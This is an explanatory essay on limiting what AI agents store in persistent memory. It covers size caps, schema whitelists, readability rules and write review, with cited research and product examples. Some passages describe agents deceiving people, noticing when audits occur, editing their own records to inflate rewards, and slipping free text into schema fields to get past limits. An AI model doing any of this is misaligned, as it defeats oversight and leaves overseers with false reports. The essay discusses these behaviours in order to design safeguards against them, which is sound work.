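# Restricting what an AI agent may remember by content and type rather than by size

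## What does an AI agent remember, and why limit it?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can act over many steps. Many agents also have persistent memory, which is whatever the agent stores in one session and can read in a later one. A coding agent might keep notes on how a company lays out its files, a log of last week's repairs, a list of steps that fixed a fault, or a script it wrote. Because the agent reads these items when it gets new work, it can do better on later tasks without anyone retraining the model.

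This kind of memory is a way of learning, so it matters to anyone who wants to restrict AI systems that improve themselves. The simplest limit caps how much an agent may store. Other limits restrict the content, type or form of the stored items, or specify who checks them.

### The memory loop

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and on its context window, the text in front of it. In most agents the weights stay fixed after release. The context window lasts only as long as the session. Samuel Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* likens the result to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories. Persistent memory works around this by returning stored items, called entries, to the context window when they are relevant to the task.

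Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, reduces the arrangement to two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t,\ x_t,\ a_t,\ o_t,\ r_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, which may be a user's message, a sensor reading or the output of a tool. $M_t$ is the memory at that step, and the function $R$ searches it, so $R(M_t, x_t)$ is the few entries that seem relevant to the input. $g_t$ is the agent's active goals. The policy $\pi_\theta$, in practice the language model with weights $\theta$, takes the input, the retrieved entries and the goals and produces an action $a_t$. The environment returns feedback $o_t$ and sometimes a reward-like signal $r_t$, such as a test that passes. The update function $U$ combines all of this with the old memory to produce the next one.

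Suppose a debugging assistant works on the same codebase for weeks, an example Du also uses. On Monday the user writes that the build has failed again ($x_t$). Retrieval returns two entries, a description of the directory layout and a record that Friday's fix, a longer timeout, crashed the build. The goal is a working build. The model reads the message and both entries, leaves the timeout alone, and moves a library back to an older version ($a_t$). The build log is $o_t$, and the passing tests are $r_t$. The update function then adds a record of the repair, so the assistant starts Tuesday with a different memory. Without the store, it would have begun Monday by exploring the directories again, and might well have retried the longer timeout.

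The weights $\theta$ have no time index in these equations, and the second equation doesn't change them. But the agent's overall response to a given input and goal, $f_t(x, g) = \pi_\theta(x, R(M_t, x), g)$, changes over time because $M_t$ does, so the same frozen model can act quite differently in March than it did in January.

According to Du, the update function in a well-designed system appends entries, summarises them, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes entries. Any act that adds, changes or deletes an entry is a memory write. Consolidation, a kind of write that matters especially for learning, turns records of particular tasks into shorter, more general entries. Because the agent's decisions determine what enters the store and the store shapes later decisions, a single false entry can mislead the agent for many steps. For example, an agent that wrongly concludes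 that a service always returns errors will stop calling it, and will then never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake.

### Kinds and forms of entry

Surveys of agent memory borrow their categories from psychology. Du separates episodic memory (what happened), semantic memory (general knowledge not tied to a particular event) and procedural memory (how to do things). *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses finer categories: facts about the user, facts about the environment, past cases, strategies and executable skills. Seven kinds are worth distinguishing when limiting memory. The examples all come from the debugging assistant.

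| Kind of entry | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | How something is | "The payments service uses PostgreSQL." |
| Preference | What a user likes or wants | "Write dates as DD/MM/YYYY." |
| Episode | What the agent did and observed in one task | "Friday: raised timeout to 60 seconds, ran build, build crashed." |
| Insight | A short general lesson from one or more episodes | "Build failures here usually come from mismatched library versions." |
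| Procedure | How to do something, in prose steps | "Compare the version files, clear the cache, then rerun the tests." |
| Code | A procedure that a computer can run | A script that compares the version files |
| Standing aim | A goal or commitment that outlasts one task | "Keep the nightly build passing until the March release." |

An episode is also called a trajectory. A skill is a procedure packaged for reuse, often as a text file with optional scripts. The clearest example in Du's survey is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. It saves every routine it has verified, in the form of runnable JavaScript filed under a plain-language description, and combines old routines to handle new tasks.

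These kinds of memory overlap, and consolidation can turn one into another. Three episodes in which a user corrected a date format can become one preference. Du describes a customer-support agent that handles hundreds of returns and condenses them into a rule that customers whose goods arrived damaged within seven days qualify for express replacement. The rule reads as a fact about company policy, although the agent inferred it from its own cases. Hu and colleagues classify insights and prose workflows as strategies, which guide planning, and separate them from skills, which the agent can call directly. Their taxonomy has no separate category for standing aims. It includes task constraints and past commitments among the facts about a user, where they help keep a long job focused on its purpose.

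Memories also differ in form, which is separate from their kind. Text is the most common form and includes notes, logs, database rows and program files. The second form is the vector, a list of numbers that encodes the meaning of some content. Many systems use vectors only as an index for finding the right piece of text, but in others the vectors themselves are the memory. Hu and colleagues describe one agent that compresses the full record of its work on a graphical interface into fixed-length vectors and feeds them directly into the model. The third form is weight changes. The system trains the model a little further, or trains a small add-on called an adapter, until the experience affects the model's behaviour, but this creates no entry to look up. Du gives the example of a user's birthday, which nobody can locate in the weights once training has put it there. Weight changes and vectors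 that are themselves the memory are both opaque memory, meaning stored state that people cannot read.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) treats the separation as basic, with one axis for where experience is stored and another for what it has become. The assistant's three steps for repairing a build would be a procedure whether they were stored in a text file or in an adapter. An agent can therefore obey a rule about kinds of entry while breaking a rule about forms, or the reverse.

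### Why frozen weights do not settle the matter

Discussions of self-improving AI usually concern changes to the model itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a policy project, defines recursive self-improvement as a system improving its own architecture, training process or underlying code, then using the improved version to make further improvements. An agent that only edits its notes changes none of these, at least on a narrow reading. A regulator who required only frozen weights would leave that agent free to improve.

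Du cites two results that suggest how much memory can improve an agent's performance. In Reflexion, a method from 2023, a model that fails a task writes itself a short post-mortem and reads it before trying again. Without retraining, it solved 91% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, against 80% for GPT-4 without the notes. But the model was retrying problems it had just failed, so the result is little evidence of whether lessons carry over to new ones. Part of the gain may also come from elicitation, in which a note brings out an ability the model already had. MemoryArena, a 2026 test, comes closer to measuring whether lessons carry over because it links tasks across several sessions. Du reports that replacing an agent that actively managed its memory with one that relied on a long context window cut task completion on this test from over 80% to roughly 45%.

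*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* goes further and presents memory as a route to recursive self-improvement without changing the base model. It describes an inner loop that updates what the agent has stored and an outer loop that uses task results to revise the agent's rules for storing, retrieving and forgetting. An agent with both would get better at its tasks and at learning from them. This is mostly a proposal. The curves illustrating how performance might grow with memory are synthetic, and the paper calls it an open question whether memory can drive genuine continual learning. It sensibly suggests testing this by comparing the same agent's performance with its accumulated memory and with its memory reset.

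Memory also weakens the evidence from safety tests. Developers test a model before release, when the store is empty or artificial, but users work with an agent whose store has been filling for months. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in a series on agents that keep learning after release, observes that conclusions an agent once discarded at the end of a session can now persist, and that new beliefs can alter the goals it in effect pursues. Testers could build an artificial store of the same size, but they would find it much harder to reproduce the causal chains that develop over months of real work. The post is cautiously optimistic about learning that is text-based and sufficiently bounded, and considers the risks much more severe where updates are unbounded and illegible. In a conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*,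 Chan raises the related worry that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single static base model. An agent with a text memory still has a static base model, so the problem for that agent is treating a test of the model as a test of the whole system.

An older idea is to ban self-improvement altogether. *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, considers restricting approved AI development to designs that do not improve themselves. This would make several hard safety problems much simpler, but developers would give up whatever capability self-improvement could have added, and nobody knows how much that is. Limiting memory involves the same tradeoff on a smaller scale, because the entries that let an agent improve in unexpected ways are often the ones that make it useful.

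### An early proposal: DeChant's four principles

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, made an early attempt to say what kind of memory an agent should have, but not how much. DeChant expects agents to reuse pieces of past episodes when they plan, as people seem to, and worries that nobody can predict the outcome. Designers cannot know before deployment which memories an agent will have, because those depend on events that have not happened yet. It is also hard to foresee how the agent will use them. A household robot that once saw its owner fetch sugar from the neighbour's flat might go in and take some the next time it bakes, having missed that the owner asked first. DeChant argues that the influence of memories will stay unpredictable unless designers limit the characteristics of those that may affect an agent's actions.

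The other risks DeChant lists are that an agent could deceive people, become more aware of its own situation (including when audits tend to occur), and remember things a user would rather it forgot. The evidence on deception is thin. In one simulation, GPT-4, under pressure to act illegally, deceived about three times as often with a scratchpad for its reasoning as without one. DeChant concedes that a scratchpad inside one session is at best a crude stand-in for persistent memory.

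DeChant proposes four principles:

1. People should be able to interpret an agent's memories. Text, images and video qualify directly. Compressed records qualify indirectly, if they reliably yield accurate summaries and answers to questions.
2. Users should be able to add and delete memories. They might remove an episode they do not want repeated, or insert an invented one as a warning.
3. Memories should be in a format that users can isolate and detach from the rest of the system. This counts against storage spread through the weights, since methods for removing information from weights are still unreliable.
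4. The agent should not be able to edit its memories. Otherwise an agent whose reward depends on its own report of its performance could raise the reward by altering the record.

The first and third principles restrict the form memories take, and the second and fourth govern who can change them. A store of any size could satisfy all four. DeChant acknowledges some tension between letting users edit memories freely and preventing the agent from doing so. The fourth principle also conflicts with how agents now work. MemGPT, an influential design from 2023, gives the model tools for adding to its own memory, and newer systems train the model to store, update and discard entries on its own. DeChant accepts that some editing must happen when a memory forms, but wants the agent to leave the memory unchanged afterwards. Under that rule, an agent could not revise an old episode into a lesson, which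 is how much of the consolidation described above happens.

The paper gives a practical reason for limiting what an agent remembers of its own history. An agent with internet access can look up almost any public fact or skill, so keeping such knowledge from it is very hard. But no website records what the agent tried in an earlier session or how that went, so the agent can't use this information unless its memory holds it. By the same reasoning, a limit on memory does little to stop an agent from rereading a public manual in each session.

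### Five restrictions

DeChant's principles do not distinguish facts from procedures. A developer or regulator who wants to limit what an agent learns could use five more specific rules.

- A size cap limits the bytes or tokens that persistent memory may hold. (Tokens are the word fragments in which language models process text.) It applies to all content alike.
- A schema whitelist admits only entries with listed fields and permitted values. An entry might consist of a service name, a database type from a fixed list and a date, with no room for anything else.
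- A procedure ban forbids the agent to store procedures. The narrow form covers code only; the broad form covers prose steps too.
- A readability requirement obliges the agent to store every entry in a form that a person can read, which excludes opaque memory.
- Write review puts a check before each entry joins the store. The reviewer may be a person, another model or a set of fixed rules.

Hu and colleagues write the memory as $M_t \in \mathbb{M}$, where $\mathbb{M}$ is the set of all admissible memory states, and they impose no structure on that set. A size cap $B$ keeps only the states with $\mathrm{size}(M_t) \le B$. The other restrictions also shrink $\mathbb{M}$. The whitelist limits the fields an entry may have, the procedure ban limits the kind of entry, and the readability requirement limits its form. Write review applies to the step from $M_t$ to $M_{t+1}$, and what it excludes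 depends on the reviewer.

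## How much can an agent learn under a byte or token cap?

A size cap limits how many states the agent's memory can be in, regardless of what the entries mean. If the model's weights and the retrieval function stay fixed, the agent's response to a given input and goal depends only on its memory. A store of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible states, so the agent's experience can lead it to at most $2^n$ different behaviours, however long it works.

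A byte or token cap does not itself limit how much better an agent can perform with something in memory than with an empty memory. Suppose a model gets most arithmetic problems wrong when it answers in one word, but gets most of them right when instructed to work step by step. A single bit of memory could tell the agent's software whether to add that instruction. This is elicitation, because all of the ability was already in the model's weights, but the user still ends up with a more capable agent.

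What matters, then, is the smallest memory that produces a given result with a given model. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define a closely related quantity:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta)=\min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

Whether a cap can block task $T$ depends on the length of the shortest program $P$ that scores at least $\delta$ on $T$ when it can use a model with weights $\theta$. If the cap is well below this length, no memory that fits under it can get the agent to a score of $\delta$. Nobody can compute this length in general. Experimenters can only find some program that works, and its length is an upper bound. So an experiment can show that a cap is too loose to block a task, but not that it is tight enough.

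### Tokens, bytes and information

If the cap is 1,000 tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000, each token carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits, so the store holds at most about 16,600 bits, or 2 KB. The same 1,000 tokens take up about 4 KB as English text, because a token averages roughly four characters.

Ordinary text carries less information than either figure because much of it is predictable. Arithmetic coding, a compression method, uses this predictability to store a text in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability a language model gives the text. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure prompts this way, using the same model to compress the prompt and do the task. A common rule of thumb for English is one bit per character, which would put 1,000 tokens near 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes.

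The choice of unit therefore changes how much a cap permits. Under a byte cap, an agent that compressed its notes could fit perhaps eight times as much English as one that didn't. Under a token cap, strings of rare tokens could hold about four times as much information as prose. A character cap is even looser if the agent may use all of Unicode, which has well over 100,000 characters, so each can encode about 17 bits. People couldn't read such notes, so requiring notes to be readable would remove much of this extra capacity.

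### The 13-parameter experiment

In February 2026, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reported how little a sizeable gain can take. They started from LoRA, a standard way to adapt a model cheaply. LoRA leaves each weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, $W'=W+AB$. For a model with eight billion weights, even the smallest version trains about three million numbers. Their own method, TinyLoRA, changes the update to

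$$W' = W + U\Sigma Q V^{\top}, \qquad Q = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from a decomposition of $W$ into its main directions and their strengths. The $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$. If every layer shares them, the total can fall to 13 or even one. At two bytes each, 13 numbers take 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

The researchers applied this to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7.6 billion weights, and trained it by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. The model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems and received a reward for each correct final answer. Over three passes, it made about 90,000 attempts. After training, it solved about 91% of the test problems.

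It is unclear how much of that was new. The paper's text gives the untrained model's score as 76%, but its table lists 88.2% for that model and 76.0% for a smaller one with three billion weights, so the gain is either 15 points or about three. Another team measured the baselines in the table, so different test conditions may also account for some of the gain.

Better evidence comes from a second run, in which Morris and colleagues trained on 8,523 harder problems and tested on six mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K.

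| Numbers trained | Size at two bytes each | Average over six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 26 bytes | 50.1 |
| 196 | 392 bytes | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | about 200 KB | 54.6 |
| All 7.6 billion | about 15 GB | 55.2 |

An update of 13 numbers achieved about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and an update of 196 achieved 87%. The untrained and fully trained scores again come from the other team, and an update of 49 numbers did slightly worse than one of 13. Small differences here therefore mean little, but the large gain from the first 13 numbers is harder to dismiss.

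This differs from an agent keeping notes. The update changes the model's weights, so the 13 numbers would do nothing in a text file unless some software added them to the model. A training run also had to find those numbers, and an agent that writes a note after a dozen tasks has far fewer than 90,000 attempts to learn from. The cap doesn't measure the effort of this search because it applies only to what the agent keeps.

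This gain, too, probably comes from elicitation. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, mainly by writing longer answers. They add that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Meta's Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five.

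Reinforcement learning mattered too. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate worked solutions, it reached only 83% on GSM8K with 13 numbers, and matching the reinforcement-learning results took updates 100 to 1,000 times larger. Their explanation is that a worked solution contains many details, and the model has to absorb them all because it has no way to separate the ones that made the solution correct. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, but that bit is directly about success. An agent that tries a repair and runs the tests also gets right-or-wrong feedback. Nobody has shown that the explanation holds for notes as well as for weights, but if it does, lessons from an agent's own successes would need less room than lessons from examples.

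Larger models needed smaller updates to come within 5% of their full fine-tuned performance, and the researchers expect that models with trillions of weights could learn many tasks with updates of only a handful of numbers. A fixed byte cap would then allow more learning with each generation of models.

### Other tasks, and a guarantee that favours small updates

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested TinyLoRA beyond mathematics, on programming, general knowledge and database queries. They first trained an ordinary adapter, the teacher, with no tight limit on its size. They then trained 3,984 numbers to reproduce the teacher's behaviour and rounded each to one of five values. The resulting adapters took up between 3,426 bits for programming and 7,987 bits for database queries, all under 1 KB, and kept 84–97%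 of the teacher's accuracy. Again, the size limit applied only to the final adapter.

The same paper proves that small updates come with a stronger guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{true score}\ \ge\ \text{measured score}-\Delta\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $C$ is the size of the update in bits, $m$ the number of training tasks, $k$ the number of attempts at each and $\Delta$ the range of possible scores. The true score is the average over all tasks of the same kind, including ones the model has never met. For mathematics, with 7,726 bits, 456,285 problems and 64 attempts each, the deduction at 95% confidence is about nine percentage points. If the update were a hundred times larger, the deduction would be about 86 points and the guarantee would be worthless.

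The reasoning behind this depends on the length of the description, not on whether it is a weight change, so it should also apply to a text note that an agent distils from a batch of independent tasks. A short note can't contain the answers to hundreds of thousands of problems, so if it raises the score on them, it very likely contains something that also works on the next problem. A tight cap therefore pushes an agent away from rote memory and towards general lessons, which may be the opposite of what the regulator wanted.

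Vergara-Browne and colleagues found evidence both that a model can improve greatly under a small cap and that a cap can limit what it learns. They tested models fresh from pretraining, which scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised one of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. At the shortest lengths, the best programs were mostly prompts, which are much closer to an agent's notes than weight changes are. But the smaller SmolLM3 kept improving until the program reached about 6.2 GB, roughly the size of the whole model, so a cap of any ordinary size would have limited its improvement.

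Agents run on models that have had further training after pretraining. For these models, by contrast, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 KB) added very little. The developers had included training data for these tests in the later training, so most of the learning had already happened. An agent may need much more than 1.25 KB to learn a task that no developer anticipated.

### What a cap does keep out

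The counting argument sets a real limit when an agent must remember things it cannot infer. Suppose a building has 1,000 doors in a known order, each with a random 20-bit access code. There are $2^{20{,}000}$ possible lists of codes, but a store of $n$ bits has only $2^n$ possible states, so the agent's chance of reproducing the whole list is at most $2^{n-20{,}000}$. To be sure of reproducing it, the agent needs 20,000 bits, or 2,500 bytes. With 2,000 bytes it can keep 800 codes and must guess the other 200, and a better model would not improve those guesses. In readable text, with each code written as five hexadecimal digits, the list takes at least 5,000 bytes.

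A cap limits how many customer numbers, server addresses and dates of past failures an agent can keep. This may do little harm if the agent can look them up again, since the lookups make it slower but no less capable.

Long episodes run into the limit sooner. If the debugging assistant from earlier works through 50,000 tokens in a session, the full record takes about 200 KB, while a one-line lesson about the timeout takes less than 100 bytes. Under a 25 KB cap, the agent can keep the lesson but has to discard nearly all of the record, so if the lesson is wrong, it can't check the record to see why. Large code bases don't fit either, but small programs do. A program that solves Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, by trying every combination takes less than 1 KB.

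So a cap of a few kilobytes mostly removes details and leaves the short advice that could change how the agent approaches every task. A cap small enough to exclude that advice would barely leave room for a server address.

### A proof that memory size can matter

In a problem called parity learning, a cap demonstrably prevents efficient learning, even though the answer is tiny. The problem can be described with a row of $n$ switches, some of which are wired to a light. The light is on whenever an odd number of the wired switches are up. A learner sees one random setting of the switches after another, each with the state of the light, and has to work out which switches are wired. Mathematically, the wiring is an unknown string $x$ of $n$ bits, chosen at random, and each sample is a random string $a$ together with $a \cdot x$ modulo 2.

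Every sample is a linear equation in $x$. A learner with on the order of $n^2$ bits of memory can collect roughly $n$ samples and solve for $x$ by Gaussian elimination. A learner with little more than $n$ bits can instead test every possible $x$, but needs an exponential number of samples. Raz (2016) proved in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* that any learner with fewer than $n^2/25$ bits needs exponentially many samples.

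The proof begins with learners whose memory states each correspond to a set of equations that $x$ must satisfy. To reach a state with $n/5$ independent equations, such a learner must receive a long series of samples that happen to fit that state, and each sample is exponentially unlikely to fit. The chance of reaching any one such state is about $2^{-cn^2}$ for some constant $c$, and a learner with too little memory has too few of these states to be likely to reach any of them. The harder half of the proof shows that a learner of this type can closely imitate any other learner.

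With 1,000 switches, the answer fits in 125 bytes. Gaussian elimination uses up to about 125 KB, and the theorem's threshold is 5 KB. These figures are only an illustration, since the theorem concerns large $n$. In this problem, finding the answer takes far more memory than storing it, so a cap can block learning even when it leaves ample room for the result. A simpler answer doesn't necessarily reduce the memory needed. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017) cites later work that extends the bound to the case where only a few of the switches have wires.

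The theorem covers any fixed learner, even one that contains a pretrained language model. But it requires $x$ to be random, so that the model's weights contain no information about it. Agents' tasks rarely meet this condition. For example, a failed build usually has one of a few familiar causes, and the weights already contain information about them before the agent reads the first log.

Two other assumptions also fail for most agents. The first is that the learner can't look at a sample again unless it has stored it, whereas a coding agent can rerun a test or open an old file. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) extends the quadratic barrier to learners that pass over the samples any fixed number of times. But an agent that can reopen its files at any time isn't limited to a fixed number of passes, and Raz notes that the known limits are far weaker for programs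 that can always return to their input. The second assumption is that the learner has no working space apart from its capped memory, whereas an agent has a context window and scratch files during a session. If it saw enough settings of the switches in one session, it could solve the equations there with a short program and write only the 125-byte answer to persistent memory.

The theorem would be relevant if the evidence arrived a little at a time over many sessions, no single piece meant anything alone, and the agent couldn't revisit earlier pieces. An intermittent fault that depends on an odd combination of settings might come close. A cap could stop an agent from learning something there, but it would be an odd case to base a policy on.

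### Size limits in current products

Developers already limit the size of agents' notes. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* describes two size-limited note stores in Hermes Agent, the company's general-purpose agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps automatic notes and reads instruction files that users write. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* gives the limits for both.

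| Store | Limit | Related material outside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent: notes | 2,200 characters, about 800 tokens | Past sessions, skills |
| Hermes Agent: user profile | 1,375 characters, about 500 tokens | Past sessions, skills |
| Claude Code: automatic notes | The first 200 lines or 25 KB load in each session | Further notes in separate files |
| Claude Code: instruction files | Under 200 lines (advice only) | Skills, rules that load for particular files |

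Nous Research says its limits are there "to keep system prompts bounded". The system prompt is the standing text at the start of every session, so each stored character adds to the cost of every request. Anthropic advises users to keep instruction files short because long ones take up context and the model follows them less reliably. None of these reasons concerns safety. Hermes Agent scans entries for attacks, and its users can require approval for each write, but these features are separate from the character limits, which users can raise in a settings file.

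When the Hermes store fills up, the software rejects the new entry and returns an error with the number of characters to free. The agent then has to shorten, merge or delete old entries before it tries again. Nous Research recommends merging related entries once the store is 80% full, and advises against saving log files and large blocks of code. *How Memory works in Hermes Agent (and how to improve it)*, a blog post by Mem0, which sells memory software, describes this pressure to curate as one of the design's strengths. The cap again pushes the agent from details to general lessons, and here the designers intend that effect.

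These limits also cover only a small part of what the agents can read later. Hermes Agent keeps all its past sessions in a searchable database with no size limit. In Claude Code, the threshold applies to what loads automatically. *How Claude Code Memory Works*, a guide by the storage company Fast.io, describes the main notes file as an index to other files that hold the details. Procedures are the easiest content to keep outside the limits. Anthropic tells users to move any procedure with several steps out of the instruction file and into a skill. Nous Research suggests a skill for information that a recurring task needs on every run, because a skill doesn't count toward the 2,200 characters.

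## What does a schema of permitted entries keep out?

A size cap leaves the agent to decide what to keep. Under a schema whitelist, the designer makes much of that decision before the agent starts work, by choosing the permitted fields and values.

### From a sentence to a record

Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026), in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, describe a memory system of this kind called xmemory. All four authors work for the company that makes it. In their example, a user tells an agent that the team tried Postgres, a database, but latency was too high, so they switched to another database, Redis, for the session store. The schema declares a record type called ServiceConfig with three required fields, and the sentence becomes two records:

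| Field | Current choice | Earlier choice |
|---|---|---|
| component | session store | session store |
| database | Redis | Postgres |
| status | active | rejected |

The system produces such records in stages:

1. A language model decides whether the text contains anything for which the schema has a record type.
2. It decides which fields of that type the text gives evidence for.
3. It extracts a value for each of those fields.
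4. Validators check the result of each stage, including the types, ranges and formats of the values and the combination of fields.
5. If a check fails, the system repeats only that stage, asks for clarification, or stores "unknown".

Repeating single stages matters because errors add up. If a model gets each of 20 fields right 97% of the time, it gets the whole record right only 54% of the time ($0.97^{20}$). A second attempt at each failed field raises this to 98%, assuming that the validators detect every error and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. In practice, a validator can reject "soon" as a date, but it can't always detect a plausible date that is wrong. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that false facts can still enter the store this way.

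The two records show which database the session store uses, but not the reason for the switch, which might help an agent choose a database for the next service. The schema has no field for that reason, though nobody set out to exclude it.

### Accuracy on the facts a schema expects

Petrov and colleagues compared xmemory with other memory products, most of which search stored text or extracted statements by similarity, some using a graph that links people and things. The main test used invented records about companies, education, medicine and finance. In the company records, employees won promotions and changed jobs, and one company changed its name and later dissolved. Between these changes, the researchers asked questions such as where an employee now worked, or how many projects were active in a given year. A language model marked the answers fact by fact. The F1 score combines the share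 of stated facts that were correct with the share of correct facts that the system stated.

A second test consisted of a description of a series of shared lunches, written in ordinary language, and questions about who attended, where they ate and who owed money to whom.

| System | Changing records (F1) | Shared lunches (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| xmemory | 97.1% | 95.2% |
| Mem0, without graph | 87.2% | 54.9% |
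| Cognee | 86.2% | 68.0% |
| Mem0, with graph | 86.1% | 59.1% |
| Supermemory | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Zep | 80.2% | 25.7% |

These results come from a vendor that designed the tests around structured records and chose the settings for the rival products. The tests compared whole products, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from the schema. On the lunch test, the major AI companies' consumer apps scored about 92%, close to xmemory. Two simpler memory systems that kept notes in text files scored 12% and 40%.

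The results for xmemory were less favorable in a separate test of the writing step, which involved turning insurance claims into records. With a second model judging its work, xmemory got all the fields of an object right 90.4% of the time, but everything in a claim right only 62.7% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working without xmemory's staged process, scored 89.2% and 61.7%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

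Still, the results make it plausible that strict storage does little harm to an agent's accuracy on facts the designer expected, and may even improve it. They don't measure the effect of leaving other information out, because all the questions were about information the schema was built to hold.

### Ways to enforce a schema

xmemory lets the model generate a value and then checks it. Constrained generation instead prevents the model from producing a forbidden value at all. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *To Know is to Construct*, do this with a prefix trie, a tree of all the permitted strings in which strings with the same beginning share a branch. At each step the software gives zero probability to any token that would leave the tree, and rescales the rest:

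$$P_S(y_t \mid y_{<t}, c) = \frac{P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, c)\cdot \mathbb{I}_S(y_{<t} \circ y_t)}{Z(y_{<t})}$$

Here $c$ is the context, $y_{<t}$ the text so far and $y_t$ the next token. $P_\theta$ is the model's ordinary probability. The indicator $\mathbb{I}_S$ is 1 if the text plus the new token is the beginning of a permitted string and 0 otherwise, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the permitted databases are Redis, Postgres and SQLite, and the model gives their first tokens probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The remaining 0.6 is on other tokens. The constraint changes the three probabilities to 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

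The model then can't write anything outside the list, but it also has to choose something from it. If the service runs on MongoDB and the list doesn't include it, the agent will store a false value unless the designer included "other" or "unknown". Petrov and colleagues cite research that found a similar problem with grammars, which can guarantee the format of an output while distorting its meaning.

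As published, the method of Zheng and colleagues doesn't limit what an agent remembers. Its trie contains the keywords the agent uses to look up the original text, which stays in the store. When the existing keywords fit a new input badly, the system lifts the constraint so that the model can generate new ones, then adds them to the trie. A designer who wanted a whitelist would have to apply a fixed trie to the stored values.

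A third approach puts a formal condition on each memory write. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, define ways of combining security policies so that the result is never looser than any of its parts. Their condition for storing an entry $m$ is

$$\mathrm{Write}_p = \mathbf{1}\{\kappa(m)\le C_p \wedge \mathrm{owner}(m)=u \wedge \mathrm{scope}(m)\subseteq\Theta_p(g) \wedge \mathrm{ttl}(m)\le\tau_p \wedge \mathrm{sanitize}_p(m)=m\}$$

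Under security profile $p$, the entry's data class $\kappa(m)$, such as internal or confidential, must not exceed the ceiling $C_p$. The entry must belong to the current user $u$, have a scope within the areas open to agent $g$, and expire within the time $\tau_p$. It must also pass unchanged through a sanitiser that removes forbidden material.

An entry's class, owner, scope and lifetime don't depend on whether it is a fact or a procedure, so the debugging assistant's three steps for repairing a build would pass as internal data with the right owner and an expiry date. But the sanitiser could enforce a whitelist by deleting everything outside the listed fields, so that an entry passes only if it already fits the schema. The lifetime limit adds a restriction that a schema lacks, since an agent has to keep relearning lessons that expire after 30 days. When one agent calls another, the algebra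 also gives the called agent only the memory scope that both share, so an agent can't escape its limits by delegating to a helper with a wider scope.

The condition is only as reliable as its labels. Tripathi and colleagues show that the chance of admitting something unsafe is at most the chance that the context is mislabelled plus the chance that the gate errs on correct labels. Their proofs cover only the gate's errors. If a classifier mislabels one write in 50, a flawless gate could still wrongly admit up to 2% of writes. In tests covering all kinds of agent actions, their software intervened on 94.8% of violations, and agents completed 86.9% of tasks.

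Deciding whether a paragraph states a fact or gives instructions takes a person or a model, and either can be wrong. A closed list of values avoids most of this problem because software can check whether "Redis" is on the list without any judgement. The check doesn't show whether the service uses Redis.

### Free text decides how strict a schema is

The capacity of a field in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of values it can take. A record that holds only a status, a date, a component and a yes/no answer therefore has very little room:

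| Field | Possible values | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 4 | 2 bits |
| Day of the year | 365 | 8.5 bits |
| Component | 64 | 6 bits |
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Whole record | 186,880 | 17.5 bits |
| One text field of 200 characters | $95^{200}$ | about 1,300 bits |

The last row assumes the 95 printable characters of plain English text. A single text field can hold as much information as 75 of the short records. Ordinary English uses much less of that capacity, perhaps 200 bits, but 200 characters is still enough for a lesson. The assistant's insight about mismatched library versions and its three-step repair take about 130 characters together, so adding one field called "notes" would let both in.

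Fields that aren't meant for free text can still hold it. If ServiceConfig accepts any string as a component, an agent could enter "session store (clear the cache before rerunning tests)", and a validator that checked only the type would accept it. File names, tags and session identifiers can also hold free text if the agent chooses them.

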